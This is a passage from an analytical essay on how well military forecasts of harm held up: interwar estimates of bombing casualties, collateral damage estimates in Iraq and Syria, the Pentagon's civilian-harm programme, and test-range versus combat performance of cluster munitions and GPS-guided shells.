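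Officials had some excuse for trusting the higher numbers, because nearly every prominent expert accepted them. Corum lists the Italian general Giulio Douhet, the American general Billy Mitchell and the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart among those who expected bombers to devastate cities within days. In 1937, newspapers reported that a German raid on the Basque town of Guernica had killed 1,654 people, or roughly 41 per ton of bombs. That death toll came from the Basque government, which had a strong motive to exaggerate. The experts knew aviation well, but they all reasoned from the same few raids, so their agreement added little evidence.

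### Pace, place and casualties per ton

Officials underestimated the total weight of bombs but overestimated how quickly they would fall. In *Arithmetic of Stress*, a later chapter of the same history, Titmuss estimates that about 71,000 tons fell on the United Kingdom during the war, roughly twice what the 1937 figures implied. Officials thought that Germany might drop 3,500 tons on London in the first 24 hours and an average of 700 tons a day for at least the first fortnight. That average amounts to nearly 10,000 tons in two weeks, more than German aircraft dropped on London in the entire war.

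*The expected holocaust*, a historian's post on the blog Airminded, shows how much the assumed pace of bombing mattered. The historian combines the official tonnage estimates with the Barcelona casualty rate, excluding slight injuries. At 700 tons a day for sixty days, this gives more than two million casualties. The predicted attack was about 100 times as intense as the worst month of the actual bombing, but only about ten times as destructive as the bombing over the whole war. The historian concedes that perhaps nobody expected Germany to sustain 700 tons a day for that long.

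The RAF's formula predicted 17 deaths per ton of bombs, which was much too high. One ton killed four or five people in large cities and fewer than one on average across the whole country (60,000 deaths from 71,000 tons). Officials had applied a rate from London to every ton, but many bombs fell where few people lived.

A fixed rate of casualties per ton was wrong even for London. Titmuss points out that heavy bombing reduces a city's population, because people leave, die or go to hospitals elsewhere, so each further ton causes fewer casualties. The casualty forecasts assumed that the population would stay, even though officials expected people to leave. A committee in 1931 saw its main task as preventing "a disorderly general flight" from London, and the police later asked for some 17,000 soldiers to control the crowds.

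### How much was a prevention effect?

The government acted on its forecast by evacuating children, providing shelters and preparing hospitals. It had more time to prepare because the mass raids on London began in September 1940, a year after war broke out. The warning may therefore have averted some of the predicted deaths. Titmuss thinks this partly explains why the forecast was too high, along with the uncritical use of old evidence, a lack of research on bombs and an exaggerated idea of German strength. He does not say how much each factor contributed.

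Shelters and evacuation can reduce the casualties from each ton of bombs, but they cannot explain why Germany attacked later and more slowly than expected. Earlier bombing gives rough limits on how much preparation helped. If the corrected ratio of 38 casualties per ton from 1917 and 1918 is what an unprepared London would have suffered, preparation cut casualties by about half. If Barcelona's 17.2 is the better guide, preparation made almost no difference. However, neither ratio comes from a wholly unprepared city. Up to 300,000 Londoners sheltered in underground stations on one night in 1918, and the people of Barcelona had presumably learned to take cover too. Many bombs of 1917 also failed to explode, so an unprepared city in 1940 might have suffered more than 38 casualties per ton.

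The best evidence that evacuation worked comes from differences within London. In early 1941 one ton of bombs caused about 20 casualties where more than forty people lived on each acre, and only 2.9 where fewer than five did, so moving people even a few miles from the centre protected them. Yet even in the crowded districts, the casualty rate was less than half the pre-war figure. If precautions cut casualties by a factor of two or three, most of the error would still be unexplained.

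### The harm that officials overlooked

The raids bombed about 35 people out of their homes for every civilian they killed. One ton of high explosive on a built-up area destroyed about ten houses, made another 25 temporarily uninhabitable and slightly damaged 80 more. By June 1941 the raids had made about 2,250,000 people homeless, and according to Titmuss the size of the problem surprised the authorities.

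A committee had warned that a major war might destroy at least 500,000 houses in its first year and damage one or two million more. But it was studying compensation for property, and hardly anyone asked where the occupants would sleep. Officials overestimated how many people a ton of bombs would kill and underestimated how much housing it would ruin, so they prepared for more deaths and less homelessness than the bombing caused.

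They also overlooked indirect harm. Titmuss counted 6,497 more accidental deaths among children and old people in the early war years than expected at peacetime rates. Old people fell in the blackout, babies suffocated in crowded shelters and improvised beds, and children drowned in emergency water tanks. Enemy action directly killed about ten times as many people.

Mass panic, which officials had feared since 1924, did not occur. In 1938 a group of eminent psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, which would have meant three or four million cases in six months. Titmuss searched thousands of government papers and found hardly any evidence for this fear. In May 1939 a professor of psychiatry in Barcelona had told the Ministry of Health that acute mental illness had not increased markedly there during the civil war. Titmuss cautions that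 the public might have coped less well if the attack had been as sudden and heavy as officials expected.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Mass death, injury and panic | Death and injury, but homelessness affected far more people | Partly right |
| Cause | Bombs on crowded cities | As described | Right |
| Size | 600,000 killed in sixty days | About 60,000 killed in the whole war | Wrong |
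| Timing | At the outbreak of war | Mass raids began a year later | Wrong |
| Conditions of use | A short, concentrated attack on full cities | Months of raids on a partly evacuated and sheltered population | Wrong |
| Did anyone act on it? | | Evacuation, shelters and hospital beds | Right |

The grade for size depends on the sixty days. Without that limit, an error of about ten times would just count as partly right.

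Forecasts based on better bomb research still need careful scoring. In June 1940 two government scientists, J. D. Bernal and F. Garwood, predicted the effects of a raid by 500 bombers on Coventry. A 1947 government book reported that the actual raid, later in 1940, had "exactly confirmed" their forecast of damage and casualties. Titmuss noted that only 330 bombers took part and that they dropped half the expected number of bombs. If the casualties really matched, each bomb did about twice as much harm as predicted, which offset the overestimate of the number of bombs. The forecast also left out people made homeless.

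### Zuckerman's comparison of 1944

In the months before the D-Day landings, Allied bombers attacked railway marshalling yards in France and Belgium. Solly Zuckerman, a scientist who worked with the Allied air forces, compared the number of civilian deaths planners had predicted with the number that occurred. His paper, *A Comparison of casualties caused and expected in pre D-Day attacks* (1944), concludes that the predictions were generally much too high. He noted the effect of evacuation, especially in repeat attacks on the same target.

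British officials had made the same mistake about London, and planners repeated it despite years of experience with bombing. Zuckerman worked for the side that carried out the raids, which may have made low casualty figures welcome. But the British evidence would also lead us to expect people to move away after the first attack.

His way of arranging the evidence is worth copying. He grouped the targets by whether the prediction was too high, too low, or never made. He also calculated deaths per ton separately for first and later raids, which shows whether a fixed rate is adequate. An average over all the raids would have hidden the underestimates.

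### How a collateral damage estimate is made

Guided weapons let planners predict a bomb's effect on one building instead of a whole city, provided the bomb lands where the crew aims it. These weapons made up about 8 percent of the munitions used in the 1991 Gulf War and 68 percent of those used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Fox, a critic of precision warfare. Before a strike, planners can make a collateral damage estimate, a calculation of the expected harm to civilians.

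In *Guest Post*, an article for the website Lawfare, the law professor Gregory McNeal describes the American procedure. Planners must first establish with "reasonable certainty" that the target is lawful. They then choose a weapon and consult a database of how its blast, fragments and debris spread. They combine these data with the weapon's speed, direction and fuse, and with the terrain and buildings, to work out a hazard area.

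If there are civilians or protected buildings in that area, planners try to reduce the danger. They might use a smaller bomb, set it to explode underground, or aim for the corner of a room farthest from the neighbours.

Analysts then estimate how many civilians the strike would still kill or injure. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, a *New York Times* investigation (Khan, 2021), reports that they base this estimate on the weapon, the type of building, the population density and the "pattern of life", meaning what observers have learned about when people are present.

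The official guidance is classified, but an invented example shows how such an estimate can be calculated. Suppose a bomb is dangerous within 50 metres. A circle of that radius covers about 7,850 square metres, and in a district with 10,000 people per square kilometre it would contain about 79 people. If the bomb would kill or injure one in five of them, the estimate is 16 casualties. If families have moved in and doubled the population, the correct estimate is about 31.

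The estimate helps determine who may approve the strike. According to McNeal, in Iraq in about 2005 a planned strike needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or higher if planners expected 30 or more civilian casualties. So in the example, a commander could approve a strike that should have gone to the secretary. In Afghanistan in about 2010, the threshold was one expected casualty. Whoever decides must also judge whether the expected harm is proportionate to the military advantage, and a lawyer reviews the strike. The crew can still call it off if a civilian appears.

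The calculation covers only the dangers that planners know about. If they mistake a family for fighters, they do not count the family as civilians. They also cannot count people hidden indoors or allow for explosives they do not know about. The casualty limits apply to one strike at a time, so a long series of strikes that each stay within the limit can still ruin a city.

Many strikes do not get a full estimate. Khan distinguishes deliberate strikes, which planners may study for weeks, from dynamic strikes, in which they find and hit a target within minutes or hours. Dynamic strikes made up the overwhelming majority of the American-led air campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq and Syria, and officers often relied on a quick look at live video for them.

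### An estimate nobody had calibrated

The *Joint Civilian Casualty Study*, which Larry Lewis and Sarah Sewall wrote for the US Joint Staff in 2010, called for officials to check the tools and procedures for estimating civilian casualties against real-world data. In Just Security's *Civilian Casualties* (2018), Lewis and Ryan Goodman reported that the formal process "has never been calibrated with real world data". Engineers had studied the weapons' effects, but nobody had systematically compared predicted civilian casualties with actual ones.

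Such a comparison would have to cover many strikes. For example, if planners expect no deaths in each of 1,000 strikes and the strikes kill 200 people, the actual average is 0.2 deaths per strike, and planners can look for the kinds of target for which their estimates were too low. Lewis and Goodman point out that calibration might also reveal overestimates, which would let commanders carry out strikes they now avoid unnecessarily.

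The main difficulty is counting the dead. Lewis and Goodman say that US counts tend to be too low because cameras cannot see bodies under rubble, while independent counts can be too high. A useful study would therefore need evidence from the ground, at least for a sample of strikes chosen without regard to whether anyone had complained.

An estimate of civilian deaths can fail because the military doesn't know that civilians are present. On March 17, 2017, US forces dropped a guided bomb on a building in Mosul, Iraq, to kill two ISIS snipers, without knowing that civilians were there. The bomb set off explosives that ISIS had planted there, and the blasts and the building's collapse killed 105 civilians, according to the military count that Lewis and Goodman report (Khan gives at least 103).

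In early 2021, Defense Daily examined the military's documents on the strike. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. Planners did not make even an informal damage estimate just before the strike, because the snipers were threatening Iraqi troops within 65 metres and earlier analysis had suggested that civilians were unlikely to be inside. The investigating general wrote that the officer who approved the strike would have refused if he had known how many people were there. John Emery, a scholar of targeting, called this negligence, arguing that anyone familiar with urban warfare should have expected civilians in the building. The documents conflict on whether officers had received a warning of high risk.

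The planners did not know that the building was full of people or that it contained explosives, so a more accurate model of the bomb would not have prevented these deaths. The building would have belonged with the targets on Zuckerman's list for which nobody had made a prediction.

### What the Pentagon's files revealed

Khan obtained 1,311 military assessments of reports that airstrikes in Iraq and Syria had harmed civilians between 2014 and 2018. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible, meaning the strike had more likely than not caused civilian casualties. Khan and her colleagues analysed those cases together, which military officials admitted they had not done. Khan's team also visited the sites of 60 of them, along with about three dozen that the military had rejected or not yet assessed.

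Many of the strikes had more than one cause of failure, so the categories overlap:

| Cause | In the military's files | At the sites visited |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaking civilians for fighters | 4 percent of cases | 17 percent of incidents, nearly a third of casualties |
| Failing to detect civilians | A fifth of cases | 37 percent of credible cases, nearly three-quarters of casualties |
| Secondary explosions | Nearly a third of casualties | Half of casualties |

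In more than half of the cases the military judged credible, people walked into the target area after the crew had fired. These cases accounted for only about 10 percent of the casualties the military acknowledged. An analyst who counted cases instead of casualties would therefore think this was the most serious problem.

The clearest failed estimate was for a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, which Dutch aircraft bombed in June 2015. The Dutch would attack only if no civilian casualties were expected, and American planners reworked the weapons and aiming points until their model's estimate was zero. The bombs set off the explosives in the factory and produced a shock wave visible more than 750 feet away. As many as 70 people died, many of them from displaced families living in empty buildings nearby. This error was easier to foresee than the one in Mosul, because planners who know that a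 target is full of explosives can expect a second explosion.

The files were not reliable enough for a proper calibration. Investigators visited the strike site in only one of 1,311 assessments and interviewed witnesses or survivors in only two. They often dismissed reports because a short video showed no bodies. At sites where no earlier ground investigation had established the death toll, Khan found nearly twice as many civilian deaths as the military had acknowledged. At Tokhar, in Syria, military investigators concluded that seven to 24 civilians mixed in with fighters might have died. Khan documented more than 120 civilian deaths and found no evidence of fighters near the houses.

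Khan's figures cannot give a failure rate for the whole campaign either. The files began with reports of harm, and her team could not reach every site, so strikes that killed nobody are missing. A spokesman for US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, replied that mistakes happen even with the best technology, that ISIS deliberately hid among civilians, and that officers under threat often had little time. These are good reasons to expect errors, but they do not explain why the military failed to analyse its errors together, which it could have done after the fighting.

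The estimates identified the right kind of harm and predicted the direct effects of a bomb well. They failed most seriously on the conditions of use, because planners did not know who was in or near the target. Nobody can grade the estimates' overall accuracy on the size of the harm without comparing them with actual deaths, although the Hawija estimate was plainly wrong. Timing hardly matters for a calculation made just before an attack. Commanders acted on the estimates by changing weapons or cancelling strikes.

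### The case for precision

Defenders of the procedure can cite McNeal's finding that fewer than 1 percent of Central Command's pre-planned operations that followed the method had reported civilian casualties. Planners had misidentified the target in 70 percent of those cases, a weapon had malfunctioned in 22 percent, and a commander had knowingly accepted civilian casualties in only 8 percent. If these figures are right, commanders seldom order strikes they expect to kill civilians, and the method works well when the intelligence is correct.

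These figures have the same weakness as the later files, because a strike counts as harmless when nobody detects a casualty. They also exclude hurried strikes. Misidentification caused 70 percent of McNeal's cases but only 4 percent of those in the ISIS files, and planners are unlikely to have become that much better at recognising civilians. Khan reports a dissenting footnote to a 2018 military study in which Lewis and a colleague gave a more plausible explanation, that the military had few troops on the ground and so was likely to miss many of its misidentifications.

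A change of rules in Afghanistan provides better evidence. A special operations command noticed that air support for troops in combat was more likely to harm civilians when it struck walled compounds. Its commander restricted such strikes, and the number of incidents of civilian harm fell dramatically, according to McNeal. Allied commanders later extended the rule to all their forces. Other changes may have contributed to the fall, but the command did use past results to change its practice, which is the purpose of calibration. *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large Scale Combat Operations* (2024), by the US defence research organisation CNA, likewise found that American forces had sometimes reduced civilian harm while remaining effective, but judged their efforts incomplete or ineffective overall.

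Guided bombs also let a crew hit one house without bombing the whole street. Khan accepts that American bombs hit their targets with near-perfect accuracy and that, in the right circumstances, a bomb can destroy part of a house and leave the rest standing.

Fox argues that this advantage can disappear over a campaign. When an accurate strike fails to achieve its purpose, commanders order more strikes, and civilian deaths accumulate. In March and April 2003 the United States tried to kill 13 senior Iraqi leaders from the air. It missed all of them and killed more than 100 bystanders. Lewis told Khan that the military used its precise weapons to make attacks it would previously have avoided, instead of using them to reduce the risk to civilians.

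Fox admits that nobody can refight the battle of Mosul with unguided bombs to compare the deaths. He also accepts that the case for precision is stronger in counterterrorism than in conventional war. It is reasonable to conclude that a guided bomb is usually less dangerous to civilians than an unguided one aimed at the same target. Whether a military with guided bombs kills fewer civilians depends on how many targets it attacks and where, which an estimate for a single strike does not include.

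### What happened to the reforms

When Defense Daily asked Lewis in early 2021 why officials had still not calibrated the estimates, he replied that nobody in the military was responsible for the work and that it had no dedicated funding. The Pentagon had also not released any data on how well its main estimating software reduced casualties. No public calibration study appears to have followed.

In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which contained 133 actions to be finished by the end of September 2025. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the plan called for analysts to map where civilians were before an attack. The plan also created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to train and advise commanders, and a shared database of civilian harm. A reliable database would have let analysts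 test their estimates against actual outcomes.

The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that officials had made considerable progress by February 2025 but had not fully achieved any of the plan's eleven objectives. Some problems began before the change of administration in January 2025. Hiring was slow, the steering committee did not assign responsibility for each action until December 2024, and users who tested the database found it unusable. The Pentagon had also rejected a recommendation from congressional auditors to set measures for judging whether the plan was working.

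The inspector general also found that the Joint Staff had not defined how confident intelligence officers must be before a commander treats a target as positively identified, a gap that bears directly on the estimates. This leaves "reasonable certainty" as vague as "likely" in a forecast. The Joint Staff objected that the plan required it only to standardise terminology, not to set confidence levels.

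In February 2025 the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Army secretary proposed closing the center or cutting it sharply. The Army stopped paying for the database, the steering committee stopped meeting, and many commands reassigned their specialists. In May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law requiring the center. The center's staff fell from about 40 in January to nine by the end of September, according to the *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) from the Department of War, a secondary name the Pentagon adopted in 2025. The remaining staff still trained assessors, studied the American air campaign in Yemen and tested an AI assistant for analysing data about civilians.

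News reports often describe the programme as abolished, and Allam writes that the Trump administration ended it in 2025, but its legal status is less clear. The DoD Inspector General reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced no formal decision as of April 2026, and that the law still required the center and a policy on civilian casualties. The Pentagon's policy chief said the department was complying with the law because the center still had full-time staff. The inspector general disagreed because the law also assigns the center specific tasks, and warned that the department might be unable to carry out its own policy.

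In August, Rose and Allam (2026) reported in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that US forces had killed hundreds of noncombatants since the cuts, and that the reaction might lead to the program's partial restoration. Current and former officials told Allam that the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm. That is plausible, but the increase in deaths could also reflect more strikes or looser rules for approving them. The Pentagon no longer has the database project that might have helped separate these causes.

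The official toll is incomplete as well. The Pentagon acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, but its count left out everyone who died in American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Allam and Rose reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (2026) that the United States sent no delegation to a September 2026 meeting on civilian protection at NATO headquarters, although it had co-founded the group that met there. The Pentagon expected to finish a review of its civilian-harm policy by the end of the year.

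## Testing weapons before use: cluster munitions and guided shells

Collateral damage estimates rely on test data for how the weapon itself will behave. The estimates for Mosul and Hawija failed for other reasons, but test data can be wrong too. A failure rate or hit rate measured on a test range predicts how the weapon will perform in war only to the extent that conditions there are similar to those on the range.

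### What an acceptance test can show

Armies buy ammunition in lots, which are batches made under the same conditions. Most lots for the US Army's Multiple Launch Rocket System held about 3,000 rockets, which together carried about two million submunitions. An acceptance test uses a sample from the lot, and the buyer assumes that the rest will perform like the sample.

A buyer who wants proof of a very low dud rate needs a larger test sample. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007), a study of an Israeli submunition, gives the calculation. If each submunition fails with probability p, the probability that n submunitions all explode is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1 percent, this falls below 5 percent at n = 299, so a tester who fires 299 without a dud can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is under 1 percent. If there is one dud, the number needed rises to 473. To show a rate under 0.06 percent,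 the tester must fire 4,992 without a dud.

That confidence applies only to ammunition fired in the same way as the sample. Another 10,000 firings onto the same gravel would give a more precise dud rate for gravel, but not the rate for mud. Operational tests are meant to fill this gap by having soldiers fire the weapon in conditions closer to war. Testers may also imitate the enemy's countermeasures. In the United States, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees these tests. They are expensive, so the samples tend to be small.

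### The M77 in the Gulf War

Each rocket in the Army's launcher carried 644 M77 submunitions, and soldiers generally fired a full load of 12 rockets, or 7,728 submunitions. A full load would leave 386 duds at the Army's goal of a 5 percent failure rate. GAO calculated that it would leave between 154 and 1,777 at the tested rates of 2 to 23 percent.

The top figure may be too high for the Gulf, because testers had chilled those rockets to −25°F and the Army never retested them at temperatures like those of the war. But four lots that the Army withheld in 1990 had shown dud rates of up to 25 percent even at normal air temperatures. More than half of the 133 lots in stock when Iraq invaded Kuwait had dud rates above the goal.

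The Army's artillery shells carried similar submunitions but had much lower estimated dud rates, at 2 to 3.3 percent. For shells, the 5 percent limit was a requirement, and the Army had waived it for only four of 1,649 lots. The rocket's project manager told GAO that the office could not reject rockets with high dud rates, because the government supplied the submunitions to the contractor. That left acceptance tests of little use for rockets. Shells and rockets release their submunitions differently, however, so the requirement may not explain the whole difference in dud rates.

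Engineers also learned why some M77 submunitions failed. After leaving the rocket, the submunition tumbles for about a second while a ribbon shakes an arming screw loose. If the screw is still in place when the submunition starts to rotate, the rotation can tighten it again. Test staff blamed the screw for about half of the duds they examined. About a fifth had hit the ground at the wrong angle.

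Half of the lots made from 1984 through 1989 exceeded the goal, but no investigation began until December 1989. Army engineers told GAO that the designers were planning for a defensive war in Europe and had not considered the safety of troops in the target area.

In its combat guidance, the Army told commanders to consider a weapon's effect on the target, but not the danger that duds would pose to their own troops. In the Gulf, some units stopped moving because they feared duds. The Army blamed improper handling for 16 of the at least 25 American deaths from duds. In one medical company, at least 11 members collected submunitions as souvenirs despite repeated warnings, and an officer told others that the submunitions were harmless. Some exploded, killing two people and injuring seven. Most of the soldiers GAO interviewed had heard the warnings about battlefield debris but had not been trained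 to recognise a submunition.

Poor discipline contributed to these deaths, but it does not excuse the planners. If they had considered that American soldiers might be in the target area, they could have guessed that some would pick up unexploded submunitions.

The Army replied that the rockets and shells had destroyed targets quickly and so saved American lives. This may be true, but the Army did not estimate how many lives they saved. The official who made the argument also admitted that ignoring duds had increased the danger to friendly troops. The Pentagon did not challenge GAO's findings.

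The Army then changed the direction the screw loosens and expected this to lower the dud rate by an average of 2.5 percentage points. By then production was almost over, so fewer than 1 percent of the rockets would get the new screw. Even after the Army withdrew ten bad lots, nearly half of the remaining lots, worth about $1.5 billion, still had dud rates above the goal. Training changed more, and from 1993 enlisted soldiers at every level learned about unexploded ordnance.

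### No record of duds in combat

GAO had to use acceptance tests because the Army kept no data on duds during the war. Twelve years after GAO's report, the Pentagon still had no method for measuring failure rates in combat, according to *Munitions System Reliability* (Israel 2005). Kenneth Israel, a retired Air Force general, chaired a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon.

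The task force found that checks on stored ammunition usually took place in ideal conditions, such as on hard desert soil. Age, poor storage, the angle of impact and the terrain could all make results worse in combat. The task force recommended testing in a wider range of conditions and keeping a database of which munitions US forces had fired and where. A survey team that counts duds needs those records to calculate the dud rate.

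Outside groups had claimed failure rates of 20 percent or more, which the task force dismissed as generally unscientific. The objection was reasonable where a group did not know how many submunitions had fallen. The task force also pointed out that a few duds in a town can suggest a reliability problem, while large numbers in empty country go unnoticed. But without the outside figures, officials had only test results that the task force itself considered incomplete.

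### Counting M85 duds in Lebanon

Israel Military Industries designed the M85 submunition to solve the dud problem. A typical artillery shell carries 49 M85s. Each has a fuze that should set it off on impact and a slow-burning backup charge that should set it off 15 seconds after the charge lights. Several manufacturers and governments said that tests of such self-destruct designs showed failure rates below 1 or 2 percent. In 2007, when more than 90 countries were discussing a treaty on cluster munitions, some wanted to exempt submunitions that had a self-destruct device or a failure rate below 1 percent.

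Israel had fired M85s into southern Lebanon during its 2006 war with Hezbollah, but had not released data on where or how many. King and colleagues therefore worked out the failure rate site by site. A clearance team searched the surface, used detectors to a depth of 20 centimetres, and continued for 50 metres beyond the last object it found. The researchers added duds that others had already removed if they could establish where each had lain. To find out how many submunitions had fallen, they looked for remains of the shells, such as an empty casing, its crater, and the base section that drops off in the air. They counted 49 submunitions for each shell that had opened normally. If they could not tell from the debris how many shells there had been, they gave no rate.

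Three sites had enough evidence:

| Site | Shells | Submunitions | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East of Aytarun | At most 4 | 196 | 19 | At least 9.6 percent |
| South-east of Aytarun | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5 percent |
| Bafliyah | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2 percent |

Together these make 42 duds from 392 submunitions, or about 11 percent. At Bafliyah the researchers excluded another 43 duds from three shells that had opened too low or hit the ground unopened, because they wanted to measure the reliability of the submunitions, not the shells. With those duds included, the rate at that site was 25 percent, which is more relevant to a farmer.

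The sample is small and not random. The researchers learned of sites because someone had found duds there, so shells that left none are missing. This bias is probably too weak to explain the result. If 1 percent of submunitions failed independently, about 61 percent of shells would leave no duds (0.99⁴⁹). The others would average 1.3 duds each, so counting only those shells would give a failure rate of 2.6 percent. The average at these sites was about five duds per shell. The bias would be larger if failures clustered in a few bad shells, but three sites had similar rates, and three more had too many duds for a 1 percent failure rate to be plausible.

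The researchers had competing interests. Norway's foreign ministry paid for the study, and the charity that published it opposed exempting self-destruct designs. But Dullum was chief scientist at Norway's defence research establishment, and cluster shells made up 40 percent of the country's artillery ammunition.

### Why the tests were too optimistic

In 2006, Norway ran one of the most thorough tests of the M85. Gunners fired 192 shells at a flat field of sand and gravel while sensors recorded every explosion. Of the 9,408 submunitions, 104 (1.11 percent) failed.

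On such hard ground the impact fuze nearly always worked, so the test provided little evidence about the backup, which was needed only 35 times and failed nine times. Without the backup, the failure rate would have been 1.38 percent, so the feature that was supposed to justify an exemption had lowered the rate by about a quarter of a percentage point. The other 95 duds had never armed properly, and the backup works only in an armed submunition. The backup also uses the same detonator as the impact fuze, so a faulty detonator disables both.

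The size of the propellant charge also affected the failure rate. A larger charge makes the shell spin faster, and the spin can crush or break parts of the fuze as the submunitions leave the shell. In the Norwegian test, the failure rate was 0.92 percent with the smaller charge and 1.47 percent with the larger one. Israel also has longer guns that can fire an even larger charge, but King and colleagues could not establish which charge its crews had used in Lebanon.

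King and colleagues list other possible causes, including age, human error, soft ground and branches that catch the ribbon. Most of these fit Lebanon poorly, where professional crews fired well-kept ammunition at mostly hard ground with little vegetation. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the gap exists than of what caused it. About half of the duds in Lebanon had armed, compared with fewer than one in ten in Norway, which suggests that detonators or other explosive parts failed more often in Lebanon. The Israeli submunitions were six or seven years older than the Norwegian ones, though King's team doubts that age made much difference.

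### How the maker and the armies replied

Israel Military Industries cited a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06 percent, which counts only duds that have armed. In a letter to an Australian Senate inquiry, the company compared this with American submunition dud rates of 20 to 40 percent, which counted all duds. In Lebanon, armed duds alone made up about 5 percent of the M85s. To test their expectation that unarmed duds were harmless, Norwegian scientists put 133 of them in cement mixers for up to half an hour, and 32 exploded.

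British commanders who used the M85 in Iraq in 2003 assumed a failure rate of 0.74 percent, which matched the result of acceptance tests. Their guns fired 102,802 submunitions, which at that rate would have left about 760 duds. An ordnance expert who worked in the area remembered finding two to four duds per shell, which would mean 4,000 to 8,000 in all. That is one person's recollection, but a British test in 2005 also found a higher rate, 2.3 percent. The defence ministry combined this with the older result and reported 1.9 percent. Human Rights Watch argued that the promise of a low failure rate had led British forces to take less care with the weapon, which would mean that the mistaken assessment added to the danger.

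Norway had told other governments in 2004 that it would accept a failure rate of no more than 1 percent on any terrain. After the 2006 test, it extended a moratorium on its own cluster munitions. The 2008 treaty did not set a permitted failure rate. Such a limit would have been hard to enforce, and even a 1 percent failure rate would have left about 40,000 duds in southern Lebanon, where Israel fired roughly four million submunitions of all types.

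Lithuania gave notice in September 2024 that it would leave the treaty. A year later, Norwegian People's Aid reissued *M85*, which it first published in 2007, to rebut renewed claims that better self-destruct devices had largely solved the problem. It maintains that no new design changes the study's main conclusions. The charity is campaigning to save the treaty, but a government that disagrees would still need to show low dud rates in combat as well as in tests.

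### Guided shells and jamming

Guidance can also reduce the number of duds, because an army needs to fire fewer rounds to hit a target. But many guided weapons depend on satellite signals that an enemy can jam. The American Excalibur, a 155-millimetre artillery shell, steers by GPS and by inertial sensors that track its own movement.

Officials recognised the danger early. In its fiscal 2004 report, *Excalibur Family of Artillery Projectiles*, DOT&E noted that the Army did not intend the first version to resist jamming. If a jammer near the target blocked the signal, the shell was expected to finish its flight on inertial sensors. If jamming kept the shell from picking up the signal at all, it would fly on unguided and land without exploding, so gunners had to aim so that it would fall somewhere safe. The Army set stricter requirements for later versions. Under jamming, half of the second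 version's shells had to land within 30 metres of the target, and half of the third's within 20.

The Army sent the first version of the Excalibur shell to Iraq in 2007. In *XM982 Excalibur Precision Engagement Projectile*, a report to Congress on this early release, DOT&E acknowledged that nobody had yet thoroughly evaluated the effect of jamming. Its fiscal 2006 report, *Excalibur XM982 Precision Engagement Projectiles*, had already warned of a "significant risk" that the shell would not perform as required under jamming. DOT&E repeated the warning in 2008 for all versions.

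The contractor redesigned the antennas and software. In 2009 the Army fired 28 shells of the second version, 26 of them under jamming, and DOT&E reported an average miss of less than ten metres. In 2014 the third version met its accuracy requirement with or without jamming and had a median miss of two metres, according to DOT&E's *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1*. DOT&E's *Excalibur* records that by October 2010 units in Iraq and Afghanistan had fired about 200 shells of the first version with 87 percent reliability. But those units had not faced an enemy with jammers like Russia's.

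According to confidential Ukrainian assessments reported by The Washington Post in 2024, more than half of Excalibur guided shells hit their targets in early 2023, but fewer than 10 percent did some months later. The assessments attributed the drop to Russian jamming. Ukrainian gunners largely stopped using the shell, which also took longer to prepare than an ordinary one. Ukrainian officials said the United States then stopped sending it.

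The 10 percent figure is uncertain, because crews fired far fewer shells in the later months and observers did not see where many of them landed. Some non-GPS guided shells from other countries also became less effective, for unknown reasons, so jamming may not fully explain the drop. Still, the drop was so large that better observation would probably not reverse the conclusion.

It is harder to say which forecast failed, because the Ukrainian assessments refer only to "existing versions" of the shell. If Ukraine was firing the first version, the shells had a weakness that DOT&E had described in 2004. If it was firing the third, the jamming in the 2014 test was probably weaker than Russia's or of a different kind, but DOT&E's public reports do not describe the jammers used in the tests.

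A senior American defence official told the Post that the Pentagon had expected Russia to defeat some guided weapons and had helped Ukraine adapt its tactics. Some fixes worked for a time. JDAMs, American bombs fitted with GPS guidance, arrived in February 2023, and within weeks Russian jamming was making them miss by 65 feet to about three-quarters of a mile. The United States and the manufacturers delivered improved guidance in May, but Russia strengthened its jamming and the hit rate fell to its lowest point in July, though it was above 60 percent for much of the year. Ukraine also began attacking jammers with drones before firing guided rockets, and the Americans added equipment to the launchers to improve their positioning.

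DOT&E's *2023 Annual Report* described the war as "a real-world validation" of the value of operational testing. Excalibur's record only partly supports this. Testers found the weakness and the contractor worked on it, but a test can include only the countermeasures that testers know about and can imitate. Ukrainian officials expected weapons that still worked in 2024 to become ineffective within a year.

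In January 2024 Ukraine's military command asked its allies for a rocket that jamming could not affect, the unguided M26, which carries 644 M77 submunitions.

### Unforeseen, or foreseen and not fixed

Unforeseen harms need a different remedy from harms that officials knew about and did not fix. The M77's dud rates were on file, but its designers did not foresee American soldiers walking among the duds. More test firings would not have helped, but asking what would happen if the Army advanced might have. After the Gulf War the danger was obvious, and the Army decided that improving its existing rockets would cost too much. Any later casualties from those rockets would therefore result from a danger the Army knew about and left in place. Such a decision can be defensible if officials compare the cost with the number of people likely to die, but GAO reported no such comparison.

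The M85 and Excalibur do not fit neatly into either category. In both cases officials foresaw the problem, engineers worked on a remedy, and tests appeared to show that it worked. The M85 tests misled buyers because they hardly used the backup. Excalibur's remedy may have worked against the jammers of 2014. If so, the mistake was to assume that a shell that resisted one enemy's equipment would always resist jamming.

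| Question | M77 dud tests | M85 claim of under 1 percent | Excalibur warnings, 2004–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Not addressed | Right | Right |
| Cause | Not addressed | Wrong: the backup often failed or never started | Right, if jamming was the main cause |
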